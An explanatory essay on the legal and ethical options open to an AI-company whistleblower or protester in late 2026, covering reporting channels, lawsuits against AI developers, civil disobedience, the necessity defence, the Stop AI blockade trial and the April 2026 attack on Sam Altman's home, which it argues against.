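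Officials in several states already want courts to restrain OpenAI, so they have a reason to read her evidence if she works there. Florida sued the company in June 2026 over harm to children. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the state asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November. Eight states sued separately in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. But SB 53 doesn't protect reports to other states' officials, so she would have to rely on California's older law on reporting violations.

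A journalist can ask the first authority why it did nothing. But a source can be identified through a lawsuit that has nothing to do with her. While fighting a suit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog group that was not a party to the case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the group's founder said OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Many US states have laws that let journalists refuse to name a source, but campaign groups generally can't rely on them. An insider who wants to stay anonymous therefore has reason to be careful about what she writes to campaigners.

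California protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the law. If the work is dangerous but legal, her employer can usually dismiss her and give the task to a colleague. Refusal has more effect when many people join in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

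Someone who resigns gives up a job, so their warning is harder to dismiss as self-promotion. Jacob Coxon's warning was still in the news a month after he left Anthropic, as IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) shows. Signing a letter with 1,000 colleagues is much safer. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it may not protect a letter about danger to the public, and it doesn't cover managers.

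### Can a private lawsuit stop development?

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the nonprofits argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which the Attorney General could also use.

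Private plaintiffs face extra obstacles. The unfair competition law requires them to have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted its own resources to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits. To sue over a public nuisance, private plaintiffs normally have to show that they suffer a different kind of harm from everyone else, which is difficult when the alleged harm is human extinction.

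The employee would probably fail both tests, but she could be a witness in somebody else's case. The court could then order her employer to hand over the test logs the regulator never asked for.

A long lawsuit can also end without any ruling on the danger. Musk sued to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. He lost in May because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that the judge had told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. She was right, because the case was about a promise that OpenAI had allegedly broken. The nuisance claim is more promising in this respect because the court can hardly decide it without considering how dangerous the models are.

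### When is civil disobedience justified?

Civil disobedience means breaking the law openly and without violence, for reasons of conscience, in order to change a law or policy. The best-known account is in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the American philosopher John Rawls. Martin Luther King Jr. had set out similar conditions in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" in 1963. The usual list is:

- The wrong is serious and clear.
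- Lawful appeals have failed, so breaking the law is a last resort.
- The protesters act openly.
- They do not use violence.
- They accept the legal punishment.

Breaking the law can be a last resort even if protesters haven't tried every imaginable lawful step. Rawls asked for normal political appeals made in good faith, and he allowed that some cases might be too extreme to require even those. One unanswered letter to the Attorney General would still be a poor reason to break the law in December 2026, when voters had just changed the majority in Congress and several lawsuits were pending. An employee who had spent a year taking good evidence to regulators, legislators and journalists would have a far better case for doing so.

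The condition that the wrong be clear is harder to meet. Rawls was thinking mainly of violations of basic liberties that anyone could recognise, such as denying a minority the vote, but the danger of a future AI system is a disputed prediction. Peter Singer's *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) offers protesters a more suitable argument, that disobedience can be a plea for the majority to reconsider a decision it has not properly thought about. This argument weakens once the majority has thought the decision through and still disagrees with the protesters.

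Accepting punishment shows that protesters are sincere and still respect the law in general, and it leaves the final judgement to a court. Some philosophers deny that protesters must accept punishment. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that secret or evasive lawbreaking can also be right when the injustice is grave. The same dispute arises over insiders who leak documents. Daniel Ellsberg gave himself up and stood trial, whereas Edward Snowden, who revealed American mass surveillance in 2013, ended up in Russia. Snowden's defenders reply that US law would not have let him argue that the leak served the public.

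An employee who leaked a safety report under her own name could meet most of these conditions. Leaking a model's weights would be much harder to defend, even if she confessed the same day, because nobody could undo the leak if she turned out to be wrong.

### The legal defence of necessity

Even a morally justified act can be a crime. Protesters therefore often plead necessity, a defence that excuses lawbreaking if it prevented a more serious harm. The standard example is a lost hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California the defendant has to prove that each of the following is more likely than not:

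1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She believed that the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

An open reporting channel weakens the defence on the second requirement. Before SB 53, an insider could say that no official was responsible for hearing reports about a dangerous but legal model. Now a prosecutor can point to the Attorney General's hotline, and the defence will probably fail if the insider never used it.

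People who try legal channels before breaking the law may still be denied the necessity defence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American aid to El Salvador. A federal appeals court held that people who break one law to protest against a different policy can't plead necessity, partly because they can always petition Congress. On that view, petitioning counts as a legal alternative even if it has failed every time.

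In 2021, Washington State's Supreme Court was more generous to a clergyman who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil after years of lawful campaigning over climate change. It held that he could present the defence if he had evidence that the legal alternatives were ineffective. This is the better rule, because an alternative that never works is hardly adequate. An ignored report would help the employee under this rule, since she could show the jury a dated warning and the lack of any reply. But neither ruling binds California's state courts.

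The requirement of an emergency is also hard to meet. If she had three months to wait for a reply, a prosecutor will say that the harm was not imminent, and if she didn't wait, he will say that she had an alternative. She could answer both objections only if the danger suddenly became much more urgent after she reported it.

British courts have also counted the availability of a reporting channel against a defendant. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that he could not argue in his defence that disclosure was in the public interest, partly because he could have taken his concerns to certain officials. The Conversation's *Holding a placard outside court isn't illegal, judge rules* reports that English appeal rulings have since removed the defences of necessity and lawful excuse in protest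 cases. In Ireland, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (2026) has intervened in a protester's appeal to make submissions on how far such a defence should extend.

### The blockade of OpenAI

At least one such protest at an AI company has led to a full trial in an American court. Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent international ban on AI development. Some of its protests have been lawful. One member, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and asked to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He stopped after 30 days without a response, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

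Others broke the law. On 22 February 2025, several members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. In June 2026, a jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of four minor offences, including trespass and unlawful assembly.

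Before an earlier trial, Stop AI said it planned to plead necessity on the grounds that "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but a court cancelled the subpoena. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes another AI safety expert, David Krueger, as saying that the jury rejected the necessity defence. The judge therefore probably let her present it.

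Juries don't give reasons, but the defence had obvious weaknesses. Even if the jurors accepted that AI could kill everyone, they would have struggled to see how the blockade prevented it. It took place on a Saturday, and locking an office door doesn't interrupt training in a data centre. The group also had political options left. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the group is now focusing on the city's legislators, who, in Kaufmyn's words, are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She did meet two of the philosophers' conditions by acting openly and saying she was willing to accept the consequences.

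The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer expected her to serve seven days, and said the judge had also dismissed one of the four counts because of free speech concerns. She went to jail on 14 August. She was the first person sentenced to jail after a trial over an anti-AI protest. Supporters call her the first person jailed over such a protest, but the police had earlier booked Reichstadter into jail for allegedly breaking a similar stay-away order, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*.

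Kaufmyn's treatment was fairly mild. In another Californian case, KQED relayed a report that the court had ruled before trial that an animal rights activist could not plead necessity. In England, two climate protesters who closed a motorway bridge in 2022 received sentences of about three years. Kaufmyn's case doesn't settle the law for AI, since a jury's verdict sets no precedent, and it doesn't show how a court would treat an employee who had inside evidence and had already tried reporting without success.

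### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put it out. Nobody was hurt, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Less than an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that threatened Altman, warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and encouraged others to attack further targets.

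The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. An Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), gives the possible state penalties as 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. His lawyer said his client had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI and had acted during a mental health crisis, and the judge ordered an evaluation. Altman wrote after the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", rather than using the attack to dismiss the attacker's stated concern.

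The police also began paying more attention to opponents of AI. In late May news outlets reported that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had warned of large protests and "anti-tech extremism" aimed at AI and data centres. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, collects these reports. It isn't clear whether the attack on Altman's home prompted the warnings. The authorities had some reason for concern, since OpenAI had locked down its offices the previous November after threats that they linked to a member of Stop AI. But a category that includes both arson and large protests could lead police to watch people who have done nothing illegal.

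### Does a belief in extinction justify violence?

Some critics of the AI safety movement say that anyone who truly expects AI to kill everyone should support violence against those who build it. They argue that if an attack reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, which would seem to outweigh a single death.

The same arithmetic can also count against the attack. If the attack made governments less willing to listen and raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Nobody can measure changes that small, so the conclusion depends on whether violence helps or hurts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that violence would be futile is a strong reason to expect that it hurts. He also points out that a claim about AI doesn't become false because somebody could use it to justify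 a crime.

Yudkowsky compares the situation to the years after 1945. Many people expected nuclear weapons to spread and destroy their families, but they worked for treaties and did not attack the owners of uranium mines. One objection is that governments agreed to limit the spread of these weapons only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and a comparable warning about AI might come too late. This is a good reason to doubt that treaties will arrive in time, but it doesn't make attacking an AI executive any more likely to work.

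Some people who reject violence are still uneasy about arguing that it would be futile, since this seems to imply that an effective attack would be acceptable. A fuller answer is that an attack would also be illegitimate, because the attacker would be punishing people who may have broken no law, without a hearing, over a prediction that others can't check. Because of the unilateralist's curse, everyone else also has good reason to distrust his confidence. Yudkowsky has himself argued since 2008 that people should distrust their own reasoning when it leads them to do something terrible for a good end, because they deceive themselves so easily.

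### What if the state blocks the lawful remedies?

The argument from legitimacy assumes that lawful remedies exist. Its critics object that a state can suppress these remedies and that large companies can use their money to stop legislators from acting. The English philosopher John Locke argued in the 17th century that people may resist a government that has betrayed their trust, and few would now say that every rebellion in history was wrong.

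An authority that refuses to act is different from one that stops anyone else from acting. An official who reads the employee's report and decides that the model is safe may be wrong, but the employee can still take her evidence elsewhere. A government that jailed whistleblowers, barred lawsuits over AI and cancelled elections would have removed the means of correcting its mistakes.

In December 2026, the United States was much closer to the first case. The White House had opposed a state bill to protect whistleblowers, and some members of Congress wanted to block state rules on AI for three years. Either step would remove a remedy. But courts were hearing lawsuits against the developers, and voters had just replaced the congressional leaders who had declined to act.

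Even if a government suppressed every lawful remedy, Locke's argument would support resisting that government, not attacking an engineer at a private company. A more immediate worry is that police will treat lawful critics as possible extremists. An employee might not warn the public if she thought that doing so would put her on a watchlist.
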